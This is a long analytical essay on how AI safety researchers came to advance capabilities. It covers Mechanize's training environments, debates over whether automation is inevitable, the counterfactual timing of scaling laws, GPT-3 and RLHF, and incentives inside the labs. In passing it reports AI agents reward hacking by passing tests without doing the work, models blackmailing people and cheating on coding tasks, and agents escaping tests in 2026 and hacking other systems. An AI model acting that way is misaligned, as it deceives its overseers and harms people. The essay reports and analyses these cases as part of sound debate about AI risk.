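4. The AI developer uses the grade as a reward, so that training makes successful ways of working more likely.

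In a simplified version of the method DeepSeek used for R1, a model attempts each task several times, and training compares each attempt's score with the average. Suppose a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0, and two of eight attempts pass. The average is 0.25, so the passes are 0.75 above it and the failures 0.25 below. Training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the comparison. Developers therefore need tasks that their models can do only some of the time, and harder ones as the models improve.

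In April 2025, Erdil gave Patel an example of the problem this training is meant to fix. Claude could probably have told a player how to get out of Mount Moon, a cave in the video game *Pokémon Red*, but it got stuck there for 48 hours when it played the game itself. Erdil thought many human skills lacked good training data. The internet contains plenty of advice about how to do a job, but far fewer complete records of someone doing it, including their mistakes and how they recovered. An environment lets a model practise using what it already knows.

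The grader is the hardest part to get right. An agent that finds a way to pass the tests without doing the work earns the same reward as one that does it properly, which is another case of reward hacking. Mechanize's founders also wanted to simulate work that has no clear criteria for success, involves other people, or has changing priorities, and writing an automatic grader for such work is much harder.

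An environment can also serve as a test. In May 2026 Mechanize introduced GBA Eval, which gives an agent 24 hours to write a Game Boy Advance emulator, a program that lets a computer run the console's games. A developer can use the score on such a task to measure a model, or feed it back into training to improve the model. The founders could therefore use much of what they had learned at Epoch about measuring AI.

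### Customers and the Google deal

Mechanize sold to leading AI companies but would not name them, citing confidentiality, according to Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* (2025), which summarises New York Times reporting. Its investors included the former GitHub chief executive Nat Friedman, Patel, and Patrick Collison, who also backed Aschenbrenner's fund. In April 2026 it raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million, so the new investors bought less than 2 percent of the company.

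*Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026) reported that by August, Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion with Mechanize, which had about 35 employees. Google's coding models had been less successful with developers than those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Under the proposed terms, Mechanize would remain a company and keep its technology, while Google would get a non-exclusive licence and hire some of the staff to evaluate and develop models. Google had completed the hiring deal by 12 September, according to 新浪网's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026). Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile listed him at Google DeepMind since August, and Erdil now works there too. The $1.5 billion figure comes from the negotiations, so the final price may have differed.

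Other companies sell similar products. Bespoke Labs raised $40 million in July for its training environments, according to *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026). Plato raised $16 million in October to build simulated jobs, according to *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### The argument that automation is inevitable

The founders set out their reasons for speeding up automation in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They argued that people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone chooses. Their main evidence is that inventors often arrive at the same idea independently. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult each discovered the modern way to smelt aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical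 telephones on the same day in 1876. The founders estimated that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it.

People have held back some technologies, but the founders thought we could learn little about AI from these cases. Countries could do without nuclear power because they had coal and gas, but nothing could replace nuclear weapons, and many countries built them. Human cloning would take decades or longer to give anyone an advantage, while AI that replaces workers would give one quickly. A company could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once, but a person with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time.

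Luke Drago, who co-founded the start-up Workshop Labs, rejected this as fatalism and argued in *Technocalvinism* that people can still choose which technologies to develop faster. The historical evidence is also one-sided, because a list of inventions that several people made cannot include those that people could have made but didn't.

Besides, the founders accepted that people might be able to delay or regulate a technology even if they could not give it up altogether. For someone who wants safety research to get ahead of capabilities, a delay of a few years could be very valuable. The argument from inevitability therefore doesn't tell anyone whether to hurry. (Whether it applies to GPT-3 is a separate question.)

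The founders wanted to automate work quickly because they expected it to bring material abundance, medical cures that could greatly extend billions of lives, and perhaps an end to chronic pain. If they are right, many people will die or suffer unnecessarily during any delay. When someone asked whether it was ethical to put everyone out of work, Barnett answered that a much richer society would outweigh the loss of jobs. These benefits are a good argument for speed if going faster adds little to the risk of catastrophe, so the founders also needed to show that the risk was small.

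### Their reply to predictions of catastrophe

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) responds to critics who said the founders' work would destroy the world. It focuses on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training produces unpredictable preferences, much as evolution left people with a taste for ice cream, and that a sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone while pursuing its own goals.

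The founders compared AI training to a person's upbringing. Someone who grows up in a culture that condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too. The founders thought evolution was a poor comparison because natural selection acts on genes, which contain nothing that an animal learns during its life, while AI training adjusts every parameter in the network.

They also disputed the evidence that AI has alien motives. The book's supporting material cites models that blackmailed people, cheated on programming tasks or praised Hitler, but the founders pointed out that humans do all these things too. They complained that Yudkowsky and Soares make no testable predictions about present systems.

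Yudkowsky and Soares say developers will get only one try, because any method for controlling AI must already work when AI first becomes able to overpower people. The founders replied that AI will pass through many intermediate stages. They compared AI at these stages to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but cannot take over the world. They argued that developers could find and fix problems along the way, as OpenAI had done between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

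Critics replied that this practice does not remove the critical moment, because methods that worked on weaker systems might still fail on the first one strong enough to win. The claim that AI has human motives is also not very reassuring, since people with great power have sometimes abused it.

The founders' demand for evidence is reasonable, but some of it has since become less favourable to them. They wrote that people rarely, if ever, catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone. The agents that escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 hacked other systems, though they were not known to be plotting to kill everyone. The founders accepted that reward hacking was a real risk, and Mechanize designs its environments for the kind of reinforcement learning that now worries Christiano.

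### Erdil's forecasts

When Mechanize launched, its founders expected full automation to take much longer than many people in AI did. Erdil told Patel that AI might be able to do everything a remote worker does by about 2045, and Besiroglu's estimate was about five years earlier. Besiroglu said the compute used for the largest models had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude in a decade, and that roughly every three orders of magnitude had brought a major new ability, such as fluent language. He thought AI still lacked several such abilities, but that compute could grow by only three or four more orders of magnitude before paying for it took up a sizeable share of world output. He also thought the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, was not very useful.

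Erdil took the possibility more seriously in November 2026, in a discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil saw about a 20 percent chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent. They disagreed mainly about whether AI could speed up research enormously without more chips, which Erdil thought 10 to 20 percent likely within three years. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

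Erdil's expectations about AI playing video games changed more. In 2025 he thought AI was still very far from being able to pick up and play an arbitrary game from the online store Steam, and Besiroglu said that an AI finishing an unfamiliar game would substantially change his mind. Erdil now expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam in 2027, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

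He still thought it was too early to pause AI development, but he agreed with Kokotajlo that society needed a sensible plan. A one-in-five chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 also weakens the founders' reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, because an explosion would leave developers much less time to find and fix problems at the intermediate stages.

### Whether the founders ever had a safety motive

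Holly Elmore, head of the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a "traitor" when he announced the company. Fortune also quoted someone on X who took the announcement as near confirmation that Epoch's research had been "directly feeding into frontier capability work". Barnett had left Epoch by then, but Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay about another month.

There is little evidence that the founders shared the safety movement's aims, which they would have had to do before they could betray it. Besiroglu had worked at MIT and at the forecasting site Metaculus, according to Welcome to the Jungle, a recruitment site. He then helped to start Epoch AI, which took money from donors worried about AI, but its stated mission was measurement. Epoch lists Erdil's interests as mathematics, statistics, economics and forecasting. While still at Epoch, Erdil and Barnett recorded a podcast about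 AI timelines in which, according to Epoch's summary, they wanted to move beyond "utopia vs. doom" narratives.

Barnett is the most likely of the three to have changed his mind. He had been a scriptwriter for Rational Animations, a YouTube channel that has made videos about AI risk. Kulveit compared his recent writing with a comment from about two years earlier and thought Barnett had predicted much the same future but felt quite differently about it. Another participant in the discussion thought the founders had held similar views well before they started Mechanize, so they had not adopted them to suit the company. Kulveit also objected to the founders' ethics. As he understands it, they think any AI with goals of its own deserves moral consideration, and so they would not much mind if AI replaced humanity. If he is right, they disagree with the safety community about values as well as about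 the level of risk.

None of the three founders clearly meets the first condition for a case, which is evidence of a safety motive from before the capability work. Open Philanthropy meets it as a funder, but it contributed to capabilities only indirectly. It helped fund the organisation where the founders built their expertise and reputations, not Mechanize. It made its last general grant to that organisation only two months before Mechanize launched. The grant's stated purpose was research on the "trajectory and impact of AI", which people can do well without sharing the foundation's worries.

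## Would the same progress have come without them?

The Mechanize founders' stories about aluminium and the telephone are examples of multiple discovery, in which several people independently make the same discovery at about the same time. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases, including calculus, and asked whether inventions are inevitable once a society has the necessary ingredients. Robert Merton went further in 1961, arguing that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science, and that many discoveries with one known discoverer would have had several if the first publication had not led others to stop.

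Individuals can still matter on this view. Merton found that the physicist Lord Kelvin made at least 32 discoveries that others also made independently, about 30 people in all. Each of them could have replaced Kelvin on a discovery they shared, but it would have taken all of them to replace him entirely. Amodei contributed to the scaling laws, GPT-3 and RLHF, so even if a different person could have replaced him on each, that would not quite be the same as one person replacing him on all three.

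A long list of multiples is also weaker evidence that discoveries are inevitable than it seems. In 1963 the historian Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded people, each reaching at random for one of 1,000 apples. The chance that exactly k people reach for a given apple is about 1 / (e × k!). On average, 368 apples attract nobody, 368 attract one person and 264 attract two or more. The model gives 184 apples with exactly two people, and Merton's collection of 264 multiples contained 179 with exactly two discoverers. The real record therefore looks much like what we would expect if more than a third of possible discoveries were missed.

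For someone who wants time to make AI safe, how much sooner a discovery came matters more than whether it would have come eventually. Merton studied cases where people independently made the same discovery. In about a fifth of them, the discoveries came within a year of each other, but in about a third they were ten or more years apart.

### Scaling laws

Researchers had been fitting curves to neural network errors for more than 25 years when Kaplan and colleagues published power laws for model size, data and compute in January 2020.

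- 1993, Bell Labs: Corinna Cortes and colleagues wanted to avoid training poor classifiers on a whole database. They trained on small subsets and fitted the error to a + b / n^α, where n is the number of examples and a is the error that would remain with unlimited data. They varied only the data, and their networks were tiny by later standards.
- December 2017, Baidu: Joel Hestness and colleagues found power laws in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech. Better network designs lowered the error but rarely changed the exponent. They also measured how fast models had to grow to make use of more data, but they had no law for compute.
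- September 2019, MIT: Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted a single formula to model size and data together, and used small training runs to predict the results of larger ones. They worked with small standard datasets and also left out compute.

Kaplan and colleagues described the Baidu research as perhaps the closest to their own, and noted that Rosenfeld's paper had appeared after they finished. That timing fits Hao's report that OpenAI held back its results for about six months. Even if OpenAI had never published, the basic pattern would have been public by the end of 2019.

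The Baidu paper is especially useful evidence because Amodei had noticed the same pattern at the same laboratory. He left about two years before the paper came out, and the people who wrote it had no known connection to AI safety. But none of the three groups produced a law for compute or advice on how to divide a budget, the parts most useful for justifying an expensive model. It is harder to say how long those would have taken.

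### Large language models

Several companies trained large language models in the ten months before the GPT-3 paper.

| Date | Model | Developer | Parameters | What it lacked compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | Megatron-LM | Nvidia | 8.3 billion | Scale; mainly a demonstration of training across many chips |
| October 2019 | T5 | Google | 11 billion | Scale; needed further training for each task |
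| January 2020 | Meena | Google | 2.6 billion | Breadth; learned only from social-media conversations |
| February 2020 | Turing-NLG | Microsoft | 17 billion | Scale; tested mainly on summaries and direct answers |

None of these developers had shown that a very large model could pick up many different tasks from a few examples in its prompt, which was GPT-3's main result.

These models were also not all independent of OpenAI. Nvidia used GPT-2's design for its largest model, and Microsoft built Turing-NLG using Nvidia's software after investing in OpenAI. Without GPT-2, which Amodei's team scaled up, Nvidia and Microsoft might not have trained such models when they did. Google's models are better evidence. T5 followed from Google's own earlier language model, BERT, and Meena grew out of engineer Daniel De Freitas's side project to build a chatbot that could talk about anything.

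### Learning from human preferences

The idea behind RLHF was older than OpenAI, and other groups kept developing it after Christiano and colleagues published their version in June 2017.

- 2008, University of Texas at Austin: Brad Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER, in which a person praises or criticises an agent while it plays *Tetris*. A model learns to predict this feedback, and the agent picks the move with the highest prediction. The researchers had to describe the board to the agent using features they designed by hand.
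- 2011 to 2014, France: Riad Akrour and colleagues asked people to compare an agent's attempts, and inferred from the answers what they valued. Christiano and colleagues said they followed the same basic approach. Akrour's tasks were very small and also relied on hand-designed features.
- September 2017, the US Army Research Laboratory and Texas: Deep TAMER used a neural network to learn the Atari game *Bowling* from the screen. Fifteen minutes of feedback was enough for it to outscore people, but the researchers tested it only on this one simple game.
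- May 2018, Heidelberg: Julia Kreutzer and colleagues trained a reward model on human ratings of translations and used it to improve a translation system. They had relatively few ratings, and the system did only one task.
- September 2019, Darmstadt: Florian Böhm and colleagues trained a reward model on 2,500 ratings of summaries, then used reinforcement learning to write better ones. Their paper appeared about two weeks before OpenAI's first results on language, but they used a much smaller set of judgements than OpenAI later collected.

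Habryka had asked for an example of an RLHF team that Christiano had not influenced. Deep TAMER comes close, because it grew out of the 2008 research. The two language projects are weaker examples, since both came after the 2017 paper and could have been influenced by it.

These precursors support Christiano's belief that others would have developed RLHF. But the academic groups had no model like GPT-3 to train and could not pay for tens of thousands of comparisons. They would probably have found the method well before anyone could use it to make a general assistant, so its commercial effect depended on who built the large models.

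### Having the idea and paying for it

All three ideas were already in circulation, so the stronger claim for OpenAI's importance concerns money. Hao argues that only OpenAI could have produced the enormous costs of large models and the race to scale them up, because it had billionaire founders, an unusual ideology and an exceptional fundraiser in Altman. A Chinese AI researcher told her that no team in China could have raised $1 billion, let alone $10 billion, without explaining what the technology would look like and what it would be good for.

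In a footnote to *What just happened?*, Ngo replies that Hao doesn't take Moore's law, the long-running fall in the cost of computing, seriously enough. If training gets cheaper every year, a model that only OpenAI would pay for in 2020 will eventually fit into an ordinary research budget.

Ngo is surely right that large language models could have come from somewhere other than OpenAI, but Hao's claim is slightly different. Hao is mostly writing about the later spending by companies, which reached hundreds of times what GPT-3 had cost, and cheaper computing does not explain that increase.

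The blogger henryaj admits in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* that nobody knows what would have happened otherwise, but doubts that anyone else was spending millions of dollars on training language models or wanted to. Google was closer to doing so than this suggests. It trained its language model Meena for 30 days on 2,048 processor cores, which would have cost about $1.5 million at Google's public rental price of roughly $1 per core per hour. David Patterson and colleagues, mostly at Google, later calculated that training Meena took about 1.1 × 10^23 operations. That is more than a third of GPT-3's 3.1 × 10^23, although Meena had far fewer parameters.

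Google was more hesitant about releasing its chatbot than about training it. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that De Freitas and his colleague Noam Shazeer had pushed for a public demonstration, and that executives refused because the system did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. The two left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which released its chatbot to the public in September 2022, more than two months before ChatGPT.

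This weakens the claim that only OpenAI would have made the bet. But a company that spends $1.5 million on a chatbot might still refuse to spend many times more on a general text predictor with no obvious use. Google had the means to build GPT-3 in 2020, but as far as outsiders know, it had no plan to.

henryaj suggests the physicist Leo Szilard as a model for restraint. Szilard tried to keep the nuclear chain reaction secret in the 1930s and pushed for an American bomb only when he feared a German one. His experience also shows the limits of restraint. In early 1939 he asked a French group to withhold its measurements of the neutrons released in fission. The group published anyway, and within days German scientists were writing to their government about nuclear energy.

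Secrecy may have worked better the following year, when Szilard and Enrico Fermi kept quiet about how well pure graphite would work in a reactor. The German project instead chose heavy water, which was very scarce. Historians disagree about how much the secrecy contributed to that choice, but rivals working on the same problem still missed an important step.

### An estimate from falling costs

Ngo does not say how long cheaper computing would have taken to produce another GPT-3. A simple formula gives a rough answer:

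T = ln(C / B) / ln(f)

C is the cost of training GPT-3 in 2020, B is the most that another group would have spent, and f is the factor by which the cost of the same training falls each year. T is the number of years until that cost falls to B.

GPT-3's compute cost an estimated $5 million, as cited earlier. Clark's figures, a useful guide to f, imply that the cost of training GPT-2 fell 200-fold between 2019 and 2024, or about 2.9-fold a year. That drop reflects better software and training methods as well as better chips. If only chips improved, and costs halved every two years, f would be about 1.4.

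With a budget of $1.5 million, roughly what Meena cost, C / B is 3.3. At the faster rate, T is 1.20 / 1.06, or about 1.1 years.

| Most another group would spend | Delay if costs fall 2.9-fold a year | Delay if costs halve every two years |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5 million (Meena) | 1.1 years | 3.5 years |
| $500,000 | 2.2 years | 6.6 years |
| $50,000 (GPT-2) | 4.3 years | 13 years |

The first row seems the most realistic, because Google had already spent that much. The faster rate is probably too high, since excitement about GPT-3 and ChatGPT drew in many of the people who made training cheaper. The slower rate leaves out all software progress and any growth in budgets. A reasonable guess is therefore that a second company could have trained GPT-3 after a delay of one to three and a half years, without raising its spending.

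The result is sensitive to C, the cost of GPT-3, which some analysts put at more than $10 million. Doubling C adds about eight months at the faster rate and two years at the slower one. The formula also leaves out the decision to build the model. A company might have been able to afford the model for years without seeing a reason to build it, or might have decided earlier that it was worth building and increased its budget.

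### What the published guesses assume

The critic who regretted supporting Anthropic's founders guessed that OpenAI's existence had brought a product like ChatGPT forward by "at least a few years". A commenter on *What just happened?* thought that the AI safety community had sped up AI by 24 to 48 months at most. Three years would fit both estimates, since the first is a minimum and the second a maximum.

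The critic's guess depends on three assumptions: that Google would have remained cautious, that nobody else was ready to train on so much text, and that OpenAI might have run out of computing power if GPT-2 had not helped to secure Microsoft's money. The second looks wrong, because Google trained T5 on about 750 gigabytes of web text in 2019, much more than OpenAI used for GPT-2. The third is uncertain, because Microsoft's leaders favoured the investment before the demonstration to Gates.

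The commenter assumes that powerful AI was already within reach, and that developers mainly had to add computing power and scale up small models, which unrelated organisations had been doing since 2012. That would explain why the speed-up was limited, but the commenter gives no calculation for the 24 or 48 months.

An analyst who studied how models like GPT-3 spread estimated how much the knowledge that GPT-3 existed had sped up similar work at DeepMind and Google. The analyst's best guess was six months, with a 90 percent interval from one month to 18 months. The estimate covers only the effect of knowing about GPT-3, not the effects of GPT-2, the scaling laws or the people who had moved between laboratories.

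| Estimate | What is taken away | What would have come later | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | ChatGPT's release | AGI | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | ChatGPT's release | AGI | 8–16 weeks |
| Analyst of GPT-3's spread | Knowledge of GPT-3 | Large models at DeepMind and Google | 1–18 months |
| Commenter on *What just happened?* | The safety community's influence | Advances in AI generally | At most 24–48 months |
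| Critic of Anthropic's founders | OpenAI | A product like ChatGPT | At least a few years |

The estimates in weeks are much smaller partly because Christiano and Habryka imagined removing only a product launch, when GPT-3 and its rivals already existed. They were also estimating the delay to AGI, which could be smaller than the delay to chatbots. Suppose OpenAI brought chatbots forward by three years. If AGI follows the first good chatbot by a fixed number of years, it also comes three years sooner. If its date depends mainly on how many chips the world can make, most of those three years just lengthen the wait between chatbots and AGI. The true effect could be anywhere between these, or more than three years if early success attracts money for more chips.

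Legg's 2009 forecast of human-level AI between 2025 and 2028 is weak evidence for the importance of chips. He based it on the growth of computing power, and it still looks plausible, so progress has not run far ahead of what he expected before OpenAI existed. But he was one forecaster among many, and he co-founded a company to help build the AI he had forecast.

### When "someone else" has the same worries

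People who believe that someone else will make the same advances anyway rarely say who. Ngo objects in *What just happened?* that the most likely candidates were often other safety-motivated researchers, who were giving the same excuse. His best example is ChatGPT, Claude and Sparrow in 2022.

Suppose three laboratories with safety-motivated researchers could each release a chatbot, the first now, the second in three months and the third in six months, and that the fastest company with no interest in safety would need 24 months. If only one laboratory holds back, the public gets a chatbot three months later if it is the first, and no later if it is the second or third. Each can truthfully say that its own decision matters little. Their separate effects add up to three months, but if all three hold back, the delay is 24 months.

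The excuse that the same progress would have come anyway is therefore accurate for each laboratory alone but badly misleading for the three together. The laboratories would have to coordinate to act on the estimate of their combined effect. Anthropic held back Claude in 2022, but this achieved little because OpenAI released its own chatbot. Coordination should have been easier than usual, since many of the people involved had worked together.

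Ngo's remedy is for people to choose as though they were deciding for a much wider group. One commenter pointed out that defenders of the laboratories can use the same rule. If everyone worried about AI had stayed out, the leaders of AI companies would not have warned the public about extinction, and outsiders would have found it harder to persuade politicians. People who follow the rule count the joint effects of their choices, but they still have to decide whether those effects are good.

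How long the three laboratories could have delayed chatbots also depends on how close other companies were, and in 2022 the delay would have been much shorter than 24 months. Character.AI was already open to the public. In August, Meta had released BlenderBot 3, based on a 175-billion-parameter model that it built to match GPT-3. Neither chatbot impressed people as much as ChatGPT did, and Meta would not have built its model without OpenAI's example, but both companies would presumably have kept improving their products.

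Ngo's objection is more convincing for the period around GPT-3. Two of OpenAI's strongest later competitors owed much to its former safety staff, because Irving had pushed DeepMind toward language models and Anthropic's founders had built GPT-3. Neither would have been an independent replacement for OpenAI. The most likely replacement was Google's research division, which had its own chips, a huge collection of text and a working chatbot that its executives did not want to release.

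## How safety researchers became capability leaders inside the labs

If Google would eventually have built something like GPT-3, that limits how much harm OpenAI's researchers could have done. But it doesn't explain why people who wanted to reduce the danger from AI ended up leading work that may have increased it.

In 1940 the sociologist Robert Merton described a similar reversal, which he called the displacement of goals. Officials learn to follow their organisation's rules so faithfully that they come to treat the rules as ends in themselves, and keep following them even when this defeats their original purpose. Larger language models also began as a means, because Amodei and Irving wanted models that could learn from human feedback. Displacement may explain how the models became the main achievement, but the theory is incomplete without an account of what kept people working on them.

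### Larger models and the resources to build them

Safety experiments often need a model strong enough to show the behaviour researchers want to study. For example, a model can't take part in a debate if it can't follow an argument. The need for stronger models that motivated GPT-2 and GPT-3 was therefore real, and Christiano found that most early work on debate and similar methods did poorly even with GPT-3.

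But this need has no clear stopping point. When an experiment fails on a small model, researchers have a reason to try a larger one, and when it succeeds, they want to know whether the result holds at a larger size. OpenAI's safety team could have written down in advance how large a model it needed and what it would do once it had one, but there seems to be no public record of such a plan. The need is weaker now because researchers can often study models that others have built.

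The prospect of more computing power and promotion also gave researchers a reason to scale. Amodei rose from leading a tiny safety team to vice president of research while he scaled up the GPT models. By contrast, when Leike resigned in May 2024, he said his Superalignment team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", even though OpenAI had promised it a large share. OpenAI dissolved the team that month.

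AI companies don't always reward scale. Legg's AGI team at DeepMind had trouble recruiting even though it was trying to build more capable systems. People probably advance fastest by doing what their leaders already value, and OpenAI's leaders valued scale.

### Shared teams and useful products

A safety project can become a product with little extra work when the same people and code serve both, as happened when WebGPT led to ChatGPT. But the project must also make something customers want, so working near a product team isn't enough. A researcher from OpenAI's reinforcement-learning team who studied over-optimisation, and did not work on WebGPT or ChatGPT, is confident that this research added nothing to capabilities.

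Marks argues in the comments on *What just happened?* that sharing staff also helps safety. Researchers who have worked on commercial systems notice simple improvements, such as making training tasks harder to cheat on, and they know how to add a new safeguard quickly. He thinks people who can do both kinds of work should ideally rotate between them. He also says staff who aren't primarily motivated by safety could do much of the product work. If so, safety researchers made less difference to those products than their names on the papers suggest, and had less reason to work on them.

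RLHF and constitutional training are the best-known safety methods that became product features. Ngo gives a more modest example from OpenAI, where people began working on content restrictions because early users were getting GPT-2 to write pornography, especially through the text game AI Dungeon. Lilian Weng's Safety Systems team later built safeguards and monitoring for OpenAI's products. Ngo says most alignment researchers there saw this work as a step towards safeguards against much worse dangers, though he less charitably calls it "brand safety". Any company with customers would have needed some filtering, so this is poor evidence that safety researchers had drifted, but it does show that "safety" came to cover very different jobs.

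A commenter draws on a distinction by Wei Dai, a writer on AI risk since the early days of LessWrong, between safety problems that executives can easily understand and problems that are hard to explain. Companies have their own reasons to fix the first kind. If they also give more staff and computing power to people who work on those problems, the field's output will shift towards what sells, even if no researcher changes their mind.

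### Plans that moved with people

Irving took the argument for language models from OpenAI to DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders took their plan for scaling and safety to a new company. Leike has worked at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Researchers who change jobs bring habits, unpublished ideas and a sense of what is possible, even if they reveal no secrets.

Researchers' moves between labs help explain why OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind were developing such similar assistants in 2022. But Google trained T5 and Meena with no known help from a former member of OpenAI's safety team, so labs could train large models without such moves. Researchers can also take cautious ideas with them, as Irving and Christiano presumably did when they went to work for the British and American governments.

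### Pay, status and silence

In the comments on *What just happened?*, a person who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018 says the company discouraged researchers from discussing the dangers of AI. Staff checked all external communications for secrets and risks to the company's reputation. A researcher who caused controversy could expect a stern email or a meeting. DeepMind advised researchers who were asked about existential risk to call such talk unhelpful alarmism from science fiction, and to say that its AI would be "safe by design".

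Relaxing this guidance took months of internal lobbying. The resistance came from the middle of the organisation, not the top, from people who didn't know enough to see that AGI might arrive soon. Supporting safety work later improved a person's standing. This is one former insider's recollection, but it suggests that status mattered separately from pay, since researchers could speak more freely once the company's norms changed, even though their salaries hadn't been cut.

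Kulveit thinks incentives mainly change what people believe. He says people gradually come to think that the better-paid job does no harm, or even helps, and that hardly anyone knowingly helps cause a catastrophe for money. He thinks intelligence does little to prevent this, because clever people invent better justifications. Another commenter replied that a capabilities job would probably pay ten times as much as their current one, but that they would much rather not die. Kulveit accepts that some people can hold to such a view sensibly, but he thinks he knows only tens of such people.

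In August 2026 Ngo pointed out that no Anthropic employee had publicly resigned over the company's move to the frontier, which he took as a sign that staff had gradually got used to it. Coxon resigned the next month, and senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed with much of his warning. So employees could speak out, but these statements came two and a half years after Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus.

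People may also stick with a plan because they chose it, a tendency researchers call escalation of commitment. In a 1976 experiment, the psychologist Barry Staw had 240 business students play an executive dividing research money between two divisions of a company. Students who chose a division to fund and then learned that it had done badly gave it about $13 million of the next $20 million. Those who had not made the first choice, or who had received good news, gave about $8 million to $9.5 million.

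Amodei's career fits this pattern only loosely. His plan for a private lead failed when OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, and he responded by founding another company to build large models. But the technical bet had succeeded, and he left OpenAI, whose decisions he could not control. Christiano and Irving fit even less well. They were as responsible as anyone for training language models on human feedback, yet both left the labs while the method was becoming more successful.

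### The selection of ambitious leaders

A field can seem to change its goals without any of its members changing theirs. Suppose 10 of 100 safety researchers are unusually ambitious, and the field has 10 powerful jobs. If the ambitious researchers get all 10 jobs, an outsider who looks only at the leaders will conclude that safety researchers have become interested in power, even though the other 90 are the same as before.

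A commenter on *What just happened?* makes a similar argument and warns against inferring that most people in the field are deceiving themselves just because most of its leaders are. The commenter adds that a well-meaning person who understood this selection effect might decide to seek power too, and that outsiders could hardly tell that person from the self-deceiving leaders.

Selection probably explains some of the cases. Aschenbrenner stated his ambitions openly, and another commenter remembers that Amodei, when he was new to machine learning, stayed up late programming and said he thought he could be really good at it. But selection does not explain WebGPT well, since several researchers joined that project because they thought it would make AI more honest. It is also hard to test selection on these cases, which are studied mainly because the people became influential.

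### Ngo's diagnosis

Ngo blames safety researchers' habit of judging projects by their expected effects on the future, which are so uncertain that almost any project can be made to look good. He also blames their strong reluctance to accuse anyone of bad faith and their tendency to treat dubious arguments as honest mistakes. In *What just happened?* he calls the result "pragmatic alignment". He thinks it let the term "alignment research" expand to cover a great deal of capability work.

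Ngo's main example is Christiano, who had argued well for studying existing neural networks and then joined OpenAI, where other people had quite different reasons for building them. Ngo says that readers took the success of Christiano's predictions as support for OpenAI's whole strategy, and that Christiano did not publicly correct them.

Ngo describes how people came to justify work by the other work it would make possible:

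- MIRI, and Christiano before he joined OpenAI, tried to solve the hard parts of alignment directly.
- At OpenAI, Christiano developed RLHF so that researchers could later make progress on those hard parts.
- Amodei built larger models, which would help with research such as Christiano's.

Ngo argues that at each stage, people began to treat the newer work as a typical example of alignment research. Amodei gained a reputation for caring about alignment, which helped him build Anthropic. Ngo admits that this history is "very stylized".

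Such a chain is less likely to succeed than any single link in it. To use invented numbers, suppose a larger model has a 50 percent chance of making research on human feedback succeed, that research has a 50 percent chance of leading to a way of supervising stronger AI, and the new method has a 50 percent chance of solving the hard part of the problem. The larger model then has a 12.5 percent chance of delivering the promised benefit, but it makes AI more capable immediately. That chance might still be worth taking, but someone who looks only at the next link will think it is 50 percent.

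The chain of reasoning can also become circular. Ngo has imagined people at Anthropic reasoning that because they are so altruistic, the world would be worse off if they lost ground, and so they should not give up much to support a pause. He claims that the community could no longer tell circular arguments from sound ones, not that any particular person would endorse one. An August 2026 reply to him, *did the alignment community underestimate its power*, quotes his list of mistakes he thinks the field is still making, which include doing alignment research that closely resembles capabilities research and trusting Anthropic too much, as people had once trusted OpenAI.

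Several readers thought Ngo had not proved his case. One pointed out that the people he criticises never said speeding up AI was harmless, only that other benefits could outweigh the harm, so he would have to compare the two to show that they reasoned badly. Ngo replied that he couldn't do this reliably and that his evidence was the quality of their arguments. He gave the example of Christiano, who didn't mention ChatGPT in the first version of his defence of RLHF. Ngo would like people to treat any argument that depends on hard-to-check claims about what would otherwise have happened as a rationalisation, unless the person making it has shown a lot of integrity. The reader thought this would demand too much conformity and rule out some good plans.

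The same discussion raised the question of what to compare the field with. At today's level of capability, alignment methods might well be worse if there had been no safety researchers at all, but they might be better if the same people had refused to work on capabilities. A commenter compared Ngo's complaint to accusing effective altruists of harming animals because some of them chose to work on other causes. This is a fair objection to the claim that the whole community made alignment worse, but it is a weaker defense of people who said they would advance safety faster than capabilities and then mostly did the reverse.

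Speaking up might also have achieved less than Ngo hopes. One commenter listed OpenAI's internal battles, including Elon Musk's exit, Amodei's departure, the failed attempt to fire Altman and the end of the Superalignment team. By the commenter's count, people concerned with safety won only twice, when Musk left and when OpenAI was prevented from becoming a fully for-profit company.

### Explanations that need no self-deception

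People may have disagreed about strategy. A commenter who thinks Ngo overemphasises rationalisation gives two examples. Someone who expects AI systems to do most alignment research will see better AI as partly a safety tool, and may think the field can still succeed if capabilities outpace alignment for a while. Someone else may care more about making the future excellent if humanity survives than about raising the chance of survival. Both would worry less than Ngo about faster progress, even without pressure from an employer.

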